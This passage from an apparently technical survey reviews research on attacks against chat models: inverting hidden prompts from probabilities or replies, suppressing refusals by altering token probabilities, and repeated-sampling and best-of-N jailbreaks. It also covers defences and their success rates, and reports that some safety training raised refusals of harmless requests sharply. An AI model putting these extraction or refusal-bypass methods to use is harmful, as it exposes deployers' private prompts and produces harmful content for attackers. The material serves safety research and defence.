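On general instructions, chat training lowered the inverter's exact recovery rate at 32 tokens by 5.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 11%. Each rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the drop is probably real, but it is small compared with that of the best jailbreak string in the original comparison, which fell to zero.

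For code, the base model is easier to invert when the inverter reads 16 tokens of the reply, but the chat model is easier when it reads 32. One likely reason is that chat models often restate a task before starting on it, a habit that chat training encourages and that would help an attacker who reads enough of the reply. When asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array, Llama 2 Chat agreed and described the script in almost the same words before writing any code. If each word or punctuation mark is one token, "array" is the 18th token of its reply, so an inverter that stops at 16 never reaches it.

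Chat training hindered the inverter much more on the Anthropic conversations, where it reduced exact recoveries at 32 tokens by 72%. Token F1 fell less, from 76.8 to 62.1, so the inverter still recovered many of the words. This set includes requests that Llama 2 Chat refuses. Nearly all its refusals begin in the same few ways, so their wording reveals little about the request. The probabilities behind that wording still depend on the request, but this dependence may be harder for the inverter to use. Comparing recovery rates for refused and answered prompts would show how much of the loss comes from refusals.

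These results support the 2023 claim that RLHF inhibits inversion less than it inhibits jailbreaks, because the jailbreak strings recovered no prompts exactly from the chat model on any of the three sets. They don't show that RLHF hardly affects inversion. They also don't show that inversion is the better attack on a base model, since the best jailbreak string still recovered more of the code prompts and Anthropic conversations than inversion did.

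The highest scores came from an inverter that trained on 32 tokens and read 64. Against Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51.1% of general instructions, 60.5% of code prompts and 13.0% of the Anthropic conversations. The researchers did not report results for the base model at that setting, so the 51.1% figure is evidence of how vulnerable a chat model can be but can't be used to measure the effect of chat training.

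Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was harder to invert on all three sets. Nazir and colleagues suggest that its more thorough safety and instruction training is responsible, and they call the results preliminary. A simpler explanation may be that they trained its inverter for 50 passes over the data and the Llama 2 inverters for 100. They also give no figures for the Llama 3.1 base model, so the lower scores may reflect the inverter or the underlying model more than the chat training.

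### Do chat models resist inversion by not repeating themselves?

Nazir and colleagues hypothesize that base models are usually easier to invert because they tend to repeat their prompts word for word, and that jailbreak strings work on them for the same reason. Chat models paraphrase instead. Repetition puts the prompt's words directly into the output, and words from later in the prompt may not appear until later in the reply, which would also explain why reading more tokens helps.

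Their evidence comes from following individual prompts as the inverter received each additional token. In one example, the inverter became confident of the word "afraid" when the chat model wrote "fear". But it recovered "felt" when the model wrote "have", so the output can provide clues without echoing the prompt. These examples are illustrations, and the researchers did not vary repetition while keeping everything else the same.

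The hypothesis is also hard to test against the table because it can explain both worse recovery from chat models, if they avoid repeating the prompt, and better recovery on code, if they restate the task. A stricter test would measure how much of each prompt the model repeats, then check whether this predicts the gap between base and chat recovery on individual prompts.

System messages were much harder to recover than general instructions. The researchers put each prompt from two collections in Llama 2 Chat's system message and asked the model who it was. One collection held short role descriptions, and the other held prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT. The inverter that trained on 32 tokens and read 64 reached a token F1 of 38.3 on the role descriptions and 34.1 on the store prompts, compared with 88.9 on general instructions.

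They attribute this to training that discourages models from revealing system messages. That may be part of the reason, but unfamiliarity also matters, because further training on only 50 examples from each collection raised the inverter's F1 to 50.7 and 43.7 with no change to the target model. Without a base-model result for comparison, the experiment cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of longer or less familiar prompts. Nazir and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on post-training alone to protect sensitive prompts.

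### Inversion from ordinary replies

Many providers return no probabilities, but the text of a reply also depends on the hidden prompt. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an inverter that uses only this text. It is a T5 model of the same size as the original inverter, and it reads 64 replies to the same hidden prompt. The encoder processes each reply separately, so computation grows in proportion to the number of replies, and the decoder then uses all of them to reconstruct the prompt. They trained it on 30,000 prompts, compared with over two million for the original inverter.

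The table compares its exact recovery on Instructions-2M with that of two inverters that read probabilities, the 2024 rerun of the original method and Nazir and colleagues' inverter at 32 tokens:

| What the inverter reads | Llama 2 7B base | Llama 2 7B Chat | Chat as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 sampled replies | 41.0% | 21.1% | 51% |
| Probabilities for one token | 28.5% | 26.6% | 93% |
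| Probabilities for 32 tokens | 51.2% | 45.4% | 89% |

Chat training halved exact recovery from text but reduced recovery from probabilities by only about a tenth. The true effect on text inversion may be even larger, because the inverter received up to 64 tokens of each chat reply but only 32 of each base reply. However, most of the loss is in exact wording, since token F1 fell only from 83.8 to 79.5. Chat training therefore does little to stop an attacker who only wants the gist of a prompt.

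Part of the reason may be that a chat model's replies resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues show three replies from Llama 2 Chat to a question about nonrenewable resources, and all three give the same answer and a similar explanation. They conjecture that differences between replies help the inverter. In line with this, lowering the sampling temperature from 1.5 to 1, which makes replies more alike, reduced BLEU on the chat model from about 57 to 45. Increasing the number of replies from 64 to 256 raised BLEU by less than one point.

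This attack shares features with both text jailbreaks and attacks on output probabilities. As in a jailbreak, the attacker sees only text, but the model never has to write the hidden prompt or disobey an instruction. Each reply is a sample from the output distribution, and the inverter uses the samples to work out which prompt would produce them. If a customer asks the bakery's assistant what it can help with, it might offer to suggest a cake, check a list of allergens or take an order, and each offer is evidence about the hidden prompt. A developer can train the model to refuse requests to recite its prompt, but training it to refuse ordinary questions like this one would make it useless to customers.

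Zhang and colleagues tested this on system prompts by asking GPT-3.5 ordinary questions about itself and its uses. On 1,000 synthetic system prompts, the inverter reached a token F1 of 73.8, and GPT-4o rated 99% of the reconstructions as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the original prompts. On 29 real prompts from the GPT Store, F1 fell to 37.6 and the share rated likely to produce similar outputs fell to 65.5%. The synthetic prompts came from the same generator as the training data, so the results for real prompts are a better guide to the risk, though the sample is small.

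Text inversion is easier to apply to a new model than reading probabilities, because models have different vocabularies but all write ordinary words. When Nazir and colleagues applied their probability-based inverter for Llama 2 7B Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from another developer, it scored a token F1 of 37.7 on general instructions, while the text inverter scored 61.0. They suspect that their inverter had learned to rely on peculiarities of Llama 2's probabilities.

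Some methods need only one reply. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) train an encoder to convert a reply into the kind of internal representation that the target model uses. The unchanged target model then reconstructs the prompt from this representation. The attacker needs the model's weights, which is realistic when a company builds its product on an open model. On user prompts from eight datasets, the method recovered 10.43% exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 3.99% for Zhang and colleagues' method in the same test.

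Ye and colleagues used eight replies to reconstruct system prompts and recovered two of 500 (0.4%) exactly. Yet GPT-4o scored the reconstructions 94.2 for faithfulness to the originals. Text-level extraction shows the same pattern, with attackers often getting the gist but rarely the wording. The study did not compare a base model with its own chat version, so it offers no evidence about what RLHF changed.

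Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, did compare a base model with its chat version, and concluded that instruction tuning does not hinder inversion and seems to make it easier. They had the target model generate a large amount of text, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the reversed text. The new model learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it can start from a reply and write backwards to a plausible prompt. They trained it further on 400 real prompts and their replies, then tested it on 100 others. For Qwen3 0.6B, the "exact match" score was 35.1 for the base model and 64.8 for the chat model.

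The "exact match" scores can't be the share of prompts recovered perfectly. A perfect reconstruction has a token F1 of 100, so average F1 can never be lower than that share, but the reported F1 scores are only 33.1 and 63.6. "Exact match" here presumably measures matches between individual tokens, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in the tables above. The gap between the base and chat versions is still large on every metric. A base model may drift away from the prompt where a chat model would answer it, which would make a single base reply less informative. The test used one very small model and 100 prompts, so the result does little more than cast doubt on the claim that chat training always hinders text inversion.

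Text inversion can also miss parts of a prompt that the replies don't reveal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes the assistant a historian until the user types a particular word, after which it becomes a futurist. If the user never types the word, all the replies are a historian's, and the inverter would reconstruct only that half of the prompt. It might also miss the exact wording of any examples in the prompt.

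### Why distinct hidden states do not give prompts away

An instruction changes the model's hidden state even when it has no visible effect on the reply. This follows from a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state. The proof requires that, for any two prompts, at least one setting of the model's parameters gives them different final hidden states.

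Such a setting is easy to construct. If the prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths, one can switch off everything in the network except the representation of the last token and its position, which already differ. If the prompts differ only earlier in the text, setting a single attention head (a component that lets one position in the text draw on others) to copy information from where they differ is enough to separate their final states.

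Nikolaou and colleagues looked for exceptions by taking the ten prompts with the most similar states, adding every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and comparing the results. They found no matches among more than 343 billion pairs per model. There were still none when they stored the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with only four bits per number.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found a few matches by rounding the hidden states themselves to four bits, though none at eight bits or full precision. The most similar states also moved closer together, relative to how much the prompts differed, as prompts got longer. His version of the theorem allows for a wider range of training algorithms but, like the original, does not cover the clipping that is common in RLHF.

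The theorem concerns the step from a prompt to a hidden state. Later steps produce the output the public sees, and they can turn different prompts into the same output. Greedy decoding reduces the hidden state to one token out of 32,000, which is why the bakery's and the bank's customers both read "Hello". Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" can both lead to the reply "2", and no inverter can determine from that reply which the user typed. A few top logprobs help only a little, since five of them give four equations for the 4,096 unknowns in Llama 2 7B's hidden state.

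An attacker with enough logprobs can obtain all the information in the final hidden state, but still has to find the prompt that produced it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time, using the hidden state at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then keeps the token and moves on to the second position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 trials. With only the final state, the same trial and error would have to cover whole prompts, of which there are about $10^{90}$.

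The algorithm recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 perfectly, in an average of 28 seconds. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports a different search method that recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts from GPT-2, and 97.5% with a longer search over more candidates. Both methods need the model's weights and its internal states for the whole prompt. An attacker might obtain the states from a leaked cache or from a system that splits a model across several computers, but an ordinary interface does not return them.

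The theorem helps explain Nazir and colleagues' results. If the first hidden state identifies the prompt, then under greedy decoding it also determines the whole reply and every later distribution. In exact arithmetic, reading more tokens therefore adds no information about the prompt. Yet recovery from Llama 2 Chat rose from 24.3% with one token to 45.4% with 32, so the later distributions must make the same information easier for an inverter to use.

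Morris and colleagues suggested that RLHF reduces the information in the probabilities, but a low recovery rate, like the one for the Anthropic conversations, may only mean that the inverter failed to extract the information.

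## Altering token probabilities during generation

An inverter only reads a model's probabilities. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also change those probabilities before the software picks each token, bringing back replies that training had made unlikely. This matters mainly for producing harmful content, since whoever runs the model already knows its hidden prompt.

Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, measured the effect on three chat models. They gave each model the 520 harmful requests in a benchmark called AdvBench, first without interference and then while favouring a compliant opening and suppressing refusals throughout the reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the replies were harmful:

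| Model | Direct request | Altered probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 6.2% | 89.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.2% | 94.7% |

The three models handled direct requests very differently, but the attack worked about equally well on all of them. But a direct request is the weakest text attack, so the table exaggerates the advantage of altering probabilities over text jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues provide a fairer comparison of several attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, all using the HEx-PHI requests and the same judge. An automated search for text to add to the request succeeded in 36.5% of cases. Varying ordinary sampling settings succeeded in 54.9%, and starting the reply with the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded in 57.0%. Even the text search needed the model's weights, because it used gradients.

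### Why a likely refusal is easy to remove

Suppose a chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 99.9% as its first word and "Sure" a probability of 0.1%. Nearly all users will see a refusal. But at odds of 999 to 1, the two logits differ by only $\log 999$, or about 6.9. Anyone who controls decoding can close this gap by changing one logit, or can rule out "Sorry" altogether. More RLHF could widen the gap, but an attacker could close the wider gap just as easily.

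This single intervention may be enough if the alignment is shallow, but if the model has learned to return to a refusal later in the reply, the attacker has to intervene again. Rachidy and colleagues argue that refusals are a poor defence at any depth, because someone who adjusts every token can suppress a late refusal as easily as an early one. The author of a text jailbreak can't intervene during a reply, so they have to find an input that keeps the model compliant to the end.

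Altering probabilities cannot add knowledge that the model lacks, and it can damage the text. In the examples that Rachidy and colleagues print, Llama 2's replies under attack contain many misspellings and broken sentences. The researchers count any harmful content as a success, so their success rates probably overstate how often an attacker gets something useful.

### A shift measured in other models

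If RLHF reaches its optimum, the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for a reply to the starting model's is $r/\beta$ minus a constant that is the same for every reply to a prompt. The starting model's probabilities affect only the constant. Training two models of different sizes with the same rewards and the same $\beta$ would therefore change the log-probability of one reply relative to another by the same amount in both. Someone with the base and chat versions of a small model could measure this shift and use it to estimate the shift in a larger model whose base version is not public. Subtracting the estimate from the larger model's log-probabilities would move its output back towards what it was before RLHF.

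In practice, the shifts would only partly cancel. In the earlier worked example, RLHF raises the log-odds of a refusal over the harmful reply by 6 at $\beta = 1$ and by 12 at $\beta = 0.5$. A shift measured in the first model would undo half of the shift in the second, leaving the refusal about 100 times as likely as the harmful reply. Developers also use different preference data, and the identity applies to whole replies, whereas decoding works token by token.

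In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) develop this idea into a theory. They treat a chat model's output as a systematic distortion of the distribution before safety training, and use smaller models to estimate the distortion. They call this view "a modeling choice" and do not claim that it describes what safety training does.

Lu and colleagues prove their main theorem under two assumptions. The first is that a small model without safety training is calibrated, so that when it gives a token a probability of 30%, that token occurs 30% of the time in the original distribution they want to recover. The second is that another small model correctly predicts the large model's probabilities on average, given the first model's output. The corrected distribution then predicts the original distribution better, on average, than the large model's own output does, by at least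 the divergence between the two small models. They also prove that this guarantee weakens gradually when the assumptions hold only approximately.

In experiments with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they report higher attack success than earlier methods of this kind and less damage to the models' mathematical ability. The gains were clearest on gpt-oss-120b, which they describe as hardened for safety. This is some evidence that safety training shifts different models in similar ways, but it is not conclusive. The small model without safety training also favours compliance, so its influence could explain part of the success even if the shifts had little in common.

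Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Away from Refusal* that exposed logprobs can also guide a search for text prompts. This works because the logprobs vary even when every reply is a refusal.

### Could the attacker simply retrain the model?

Someone who controls decoding usually holds the weights, so they could also remove the refusals by retraining. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, six training updates raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat to 87.9%. Rachidy and colleagues achieved a similar rate, 92.6%, by altering probabilities, although the two experiments used different requests and judges. If retraining is this easy, protecting an open model against altered decoding may achieve little.

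Retraining a model takes more memory than running it, and requires harmful examples and a working training setup. Altering token probabilities doesn't require the examples or the training setup, but the attacker has to modify the generation software, and methods that use helper models must run them for every token. A retrained model runs at its normal speed and writes normal text, so retraining may take less computation overall for someone who wants many harmful replies. Neither attack seems to require rare skills.

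People can control decoding without access to the weights, contrary to another assumption behind the objection. Some services let customers adjust logits or write the beginning of a reply, and some also let them retrain a model. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to produce a GPT model that complied with every harmful request they gave it.

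A provider can limit the effect of such retraining by using a training objective that strongly penalises changes to the distributions for the first five tokens. When Qi and colleagues used this objective to train Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before, with some loss on mathematics. An attacker who has the weights can train without this objective.

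Altered decoding is also better evidence than retraining of what RLHF did to the model. Retraining changes the weights, so a harmful reply afterwards could come from something the model has just learned, although six updates seem too few to teach it much. Altered decoding leaves the weights unchanged, so if the model then writes competent harmful instructions, it must have kept that ability through safety training.

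### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to make the later tokens safer by training Llama 2 7B Chat to return to a refusal after beginning a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, they gave the model 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal, and in the other half they trained it to refuse from the start. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

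The table shows the attack success rates before and after this training. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Automated text search, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
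| Automated text search, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model still answered ordinary requests nearly as well, beating an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. However, Zhang and colleagues later found that this kind of training made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and later tests by other researchers support this. Rachidy and colleagues' attack still succeeded against the retrained Llama 2 in 59.4% of cases. It suppresses refusals throughout the reply, whereas a harmful opening interferes only at the start, after which the model can refuse. Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of training to Gemma 2 9B, then began its replies with 500 tokens of harmful text, five times the longest opening used in Qi and colleagues' training.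 The model refused to continue in only 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The protection could also be lost by accident, since 50 steps of harmless instruction tuning reduced the refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%.

Lyu and colleagues extended the training to the whole reply because they found that a harmful passage could redirect a model even in the middle of a refusal. For each training request, their method cuts a refusal at 32 random positions and inserts the start of a harmful answer at each. It selects the position where the current model is most likely to continue the harmful answer rather than restart a refusal, and trains the model to refuse from there. This position changes as the model improves, so the training keeps targeting the remaining weaknesses.

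They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, each with a different kind of further training. In each cell below, the first figure is the attack success rate for a harmful passage of 25 tokens and the second is the rate for 100 tokens:

| Further training | Passage inside a refusal | Passage at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6%, 85.8% | 75.3%, 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4%, 34.3% | 3.8%, 20.9% |
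| Recovery from the hardest position | 2.7%, 5.9% | 6.5%, 21.2% |

Training at the hardest position also worked much better than the simpler training against inserted passages on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. But it did worse against harmful openings on Gemma 2, where attacks succeeded 13.8% to 29.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% for the simpler training. On Llama 2, the training also protected against text jailbreaks, cutting the success rate of the automated text search on 200 HarmBench requests from 34.5% to 2.5%.

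Lyu and colleagues counted an attack with a harmful passage as successful if no refusal phrase followed, as they had when testing the original models. Their training teaches the model to write such phrases, so a reply could include one, score as safe, and still return to the harmful answer. They included harmless examples in the training to preserve the model's usefulness, but did not report a score for usefulness. They also did not test an attack designed for the finished defence. An obvious one to test would suppress refusals, because this training still relies on the model refusing.

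### Deflection instead of refusal

Rachidy and colleagues instead have the model seem to comply while answering a harmless question on the same topic. If asked how to steal from a museum, it might describe how museums protect their collections. The response then contains no refusal for an attacker to suppress.

The training data combines 100 harmful requests with 34 compliant openings, which gives 3,400 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair start with the same opening, but one continues with harmful instructions and the other with a harmless alternative. Because the opening is identical, training has to change the probabilities of later tokens to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one.

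Rachidy and colleagues trained the models with a variant of DPO that adds a term for directly raising the probability of the preferred answer. This reduced the success rate of their attack from 92.6% to 34.9% on Llama 2 7B Chat, from 89.3% to 8.5% on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 94.7% to 13.1% on Mistral 7B Instruct. With ordinary DPO on the same data, the attack still succeeded against Llama 3.2 in 72.6% of cases. This may be because ordinary DPO only has to widen the gap between the harmless and harmful answers, which it can do by making the harmful one less likely without making the harmless one much more likely. Rachidy and colleagues do not test this explanation.

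Scores on short tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics changed little. These tests don't measure how the model treats legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, where a mistaken deflection would give the user an answer to a different question. Llama 3.2 refused 85.6% of direct harmful requests, down from 95.8%, but none of its replies to them counted as harmful.

Among defences that change the model itself, deflection has the most direct evidence of resisting altered decoding. But Rachidy and colleagues tested it against only one attack that alters decoding, and that attack begins with the same kind of compliant opening they used in training. An adaptive attacker could try to suppress the deflection instead, perhaps by estimating how this training shifted the model's token probabilities.

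### Checks while the model writes

Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks the reply as the model writes it. A chat model's input contains a marker, made of special tokens, where the assistant's turn begins, and safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests immediately after it. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting this marker in the middle of a harmful reply often triggers a refusal too. One version of their method inserts the marker at intervals, lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch, and stops the reply if that branch contains a refusal. Another applies a linear classifier to the model's hidden state at the marker.

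They tested the method on models from six open families, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss. After a harmful opening of 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B alone refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four benchmarks. The first version raised this to between 79.2% and 93.6%, and the classifier raised it to at least 99.7%. The classifier also cut the average success rate of four text jailbreaks on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. It worked almost perfectly even on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when the marker appeared, so a classifier can use the hidden states to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones even when the difference doesn't show in the model's text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an innate sense of harmfulness in chat models. But the classifier was trained on labelled conversations, and a base model's hidden states might contain the same information.

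The checks appear to inconvenience users only slightly. A classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds. In a test of harmless requests with alarming words, it raised false alarms on 0.4% of requests, compared with 6.2% for the version that looks for refusals. These rates cover only the checks, and users would still face Gemma 2's existing refusals, which affected 14.0% of requests in that test.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to weaken the method by training the underlying models on harmful examples. The classifier still caught about 90% of harmful openings on Gemma 2 and nearly all of them on Llama 2. They did not report testing it against an attack designed to fool it or against altered probabilities. It should still work when probabilities are altered, because it examines what the model has written, however the software chose the tokens. But as they acknowledge, anyone who controls the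 software can switch the checks off. The method can therefore protect a model that a provider hosts, but not one that the attacker runs.

Bach and colleagues showed that a provider can also alter probabilities to make a model safer. At every step, their method penalises tokens that the base model favours more than the chat model does, which exaggerates the shift from safety training. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it reduced the success rate of attacks using a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general tests changed by about a point or less, though one on recognising toxic text fell from 53.3 to 48.6. The method must run both models for every token, so the researchers also developed a version that builds the change into the weights. They report that this version reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

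### Reasoning before the answer

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to assess whether a request is harmful before they answer it. After a short introductory stage based on 100 harmful requests, the models are trained by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o as the grader. The reward depends on whether the reasoning considers safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful.

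Because safety training can weaken a model's other abilities, each update also includes tasks such as mathematics and coding. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for these other tasks. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$, the result is $(0, 2)$. The update keeps the part of the safety gradient that does not affect the other tasks and drops the part that would harm them. This holds exactly only for very small steps, so some loss of ability is still possible.

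Sun and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of safe replies to WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Its average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. For the full 671B DeepSeek-R1, the share of safe answers on another benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while the safety score for its reasoning rose much more, from 38.0% to 73.0%.

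The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of them on average across three tests, but the version that scored 98.4% on WildJailbreak refused 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training lowered this to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate, and reduced the WildJailbreak score to 95.6%.

The main safety tests used text prompts, including some from automated jailbreak methods, so they did not measure how well the training resists altered decoding. Someone who controls decoding can change the probabilities of the reasoning tokens in the same way as those of the answer tokens.

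## Repeated sampling and the limits proved in theory

A user who can neither read nor change a model's probabilities can still ask the same question many times. If each reply is harmful with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, then $N$ replies are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one harmful reply is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

In the earlier worked example, the RLHF optimum left the harmful reply with a probability of 0.59% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.00225% at $\beta = 0.5$. The formula gives these chances of at least one harmful reply:

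| Replies drawn | $p$ = 0.59% | $p$ = 0.00225% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59% | 0.00225% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2% |
| 31,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

An attacker needs about $0.69/p$ draws for an even chance of getting at least one harmful reply, which is 117 draws for the first model and 31,000 for the second. Stronger training raises this number quickly. Widening the reward gap between the refusal and the harmful reply by $2.3\beta$ makes the harmful reply ten times rarer relative to the refusal, so the attacker needs roughly ten times as many draws. RLHF can therefore protect against repeated sampling only up to a certain number of attempts, and whether a user can make that many depends on the provider's rate limits.

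### When the simple formula fails

Under greedy decoding the model returns the same reply every time, so repeating a prompt achieves nothing. With ordinary sampling, replies to the same prompt are independent, but each prompt has its own $p$, and the average over prompts doesn't determine how often repeated sampling succeeds. Suppose 100 harmful requests have an average $p$ of 1%. If every request has exactly that probability, 100 draws per request will produce a harmful reply to about 63% of them. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is the same, but 100 draws still succeed on only 1% of the requests.

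This spread has the opposite effect on a provider that wants no harmful replies at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of $n$ different queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

For the 100 requests above, the aggregate risk is 63% if they all have the same probability of succeeding and 100% if one of them always succeeds. A few requests can account for most of the risk, and a small test set may not contain them.

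A test with one reply per prompt can also miss a small probability of harmful replies that all the prompts share. If the probability $p$ of a harmful reply is 0.59% for each of 100 requests, the test finds no harmful reply 55% of the time. Finding none in 100 replies shows with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about 3%. At 3%, an attacker who repeats a request 100 times gets at least one harmful reply 95% of the time.

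Jones and colleagues try to close this gap by estimating each query's probability and extrapolating from the ten largest. They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. For most of these experiments, they computed the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model's output probabilities. This is much faster than sampling, but the computed probability may not match the rate at which sampled replies are useful to an attacker. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which is doubtful if attackers adapt.

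### What 50 replies reveal

In *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), the measure of risk is the most harmful of several replies. The researchers ran existing attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, then compared the success rate for one reply with the rate for 50. The table gives their results for an automated search that adds text to the request. The last column applies the simple formula to the one-reply rate, as if all requests were equally risky:

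| Model | One reply | 50 replies | Formula for 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover | 6% | 37% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 11% | 78% |

(Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful replies. The third model is the one that Qi and colleagues trained to return to a refusal.)

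Testing one reply per request understates the risk, but the formula greatly overstates it because some requests almost never succeed. The number of replies can also change how models rank, as Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply but less safe with 50. Switching from greedy to random sampling does not by itself explain why attacks succeed more often with more replies, since single sampled replies succeeded about as often as greedy ones (14.1% versus 16.4%, a difference that could be due to chance).

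The later version of the paper, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), adds a test with no attack text. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 46% of the plain requests in 50 draws and to 65% in 1,000. If every request had carried the same risk per draw, a rate of 46% at 50 draws would have risen to nearly 100% by 1,000. Safety training evidently leaves some requests likely to get a harmful reply under repeated sampling and others very unlikely to.

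Sampling more replies also takes little computation. One step of an automated text search can take as much computation as several hundred replies, and Beyer and colleagues raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, without using more computation in total, by shifting effort from searching to sampling. Published success rates are hard to compare because the number of attempts varies. The earlier version lists well-known attacks whose reported rates allow anywhere from one attempt to 10,000.

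The replies fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant answers of little use, and harmful answers. The text search mainly reduced refusals and hardly changed how often the remaining replies were harmful. This is what we would expect if alignment is shallow, and a further experiment supports this reading. The researchers searched for text that made the first token of the reply less predictable, without favouring any particular opening. Against the Llama 2 model trained to recover, this succeeded on 1% of requests when they sampled one reply per request and on 55% when they sampled 50. They suggest that the recovery training covered too narrow a range of harmful openings. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

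Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, use the output distribution differently. Automated searches usually look for a prompt that makes one fixed compliant opening likely. That can fail even when the search succeeds. In one of their examples, Gemma 1.1 7B gave the chosen opening a probability of over 60% and then completed the reply harmlessly. Their objective instead covers every possible reply:

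$$\max_x \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, h(y)$$

Here $h(y)$ is a judge's estimate of the probability that reply $y$ is harmful. If the judge is accurate, the sum is the total probability of a harmful reply. The mathematics is close to RLHF's, except that harmful replies get a higher reward and the search changes the prompt $x$ while the model stays fixed.

On 200 HarmBench requests, changing the objective raised the success rate of the same search from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the rate rose from 2% to 23%, and it reached 50% on a subset of requests when the search could start from harmful replies that had already worked on the undefended model. With a second search algorithm, the rate on Llama 2 rose only from 17% to 22%. Geisler and colleagues scored only the greedy reply, so each success means that the model's default reply was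 harmful, rather than only an occasional one. The search needs the model's weights, but the attack it produces is ordinary text. The low success rates of older text attacks may therefore be due more to their objective than to RLHF.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes a small random change to the request before each attempt. Earlier work reported that the share of requests that survive all $N$ attempts falls as a power law, $N^{-\nu}$, with a constant exponent $\nu$. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this, using a model from the physics of glasses in which a system stays in a trap until a random fluctuation carries it over a barrier. In this case the trap is refusal, and one reply is harmful with probability

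$$p = e^{-a-h/T}$$

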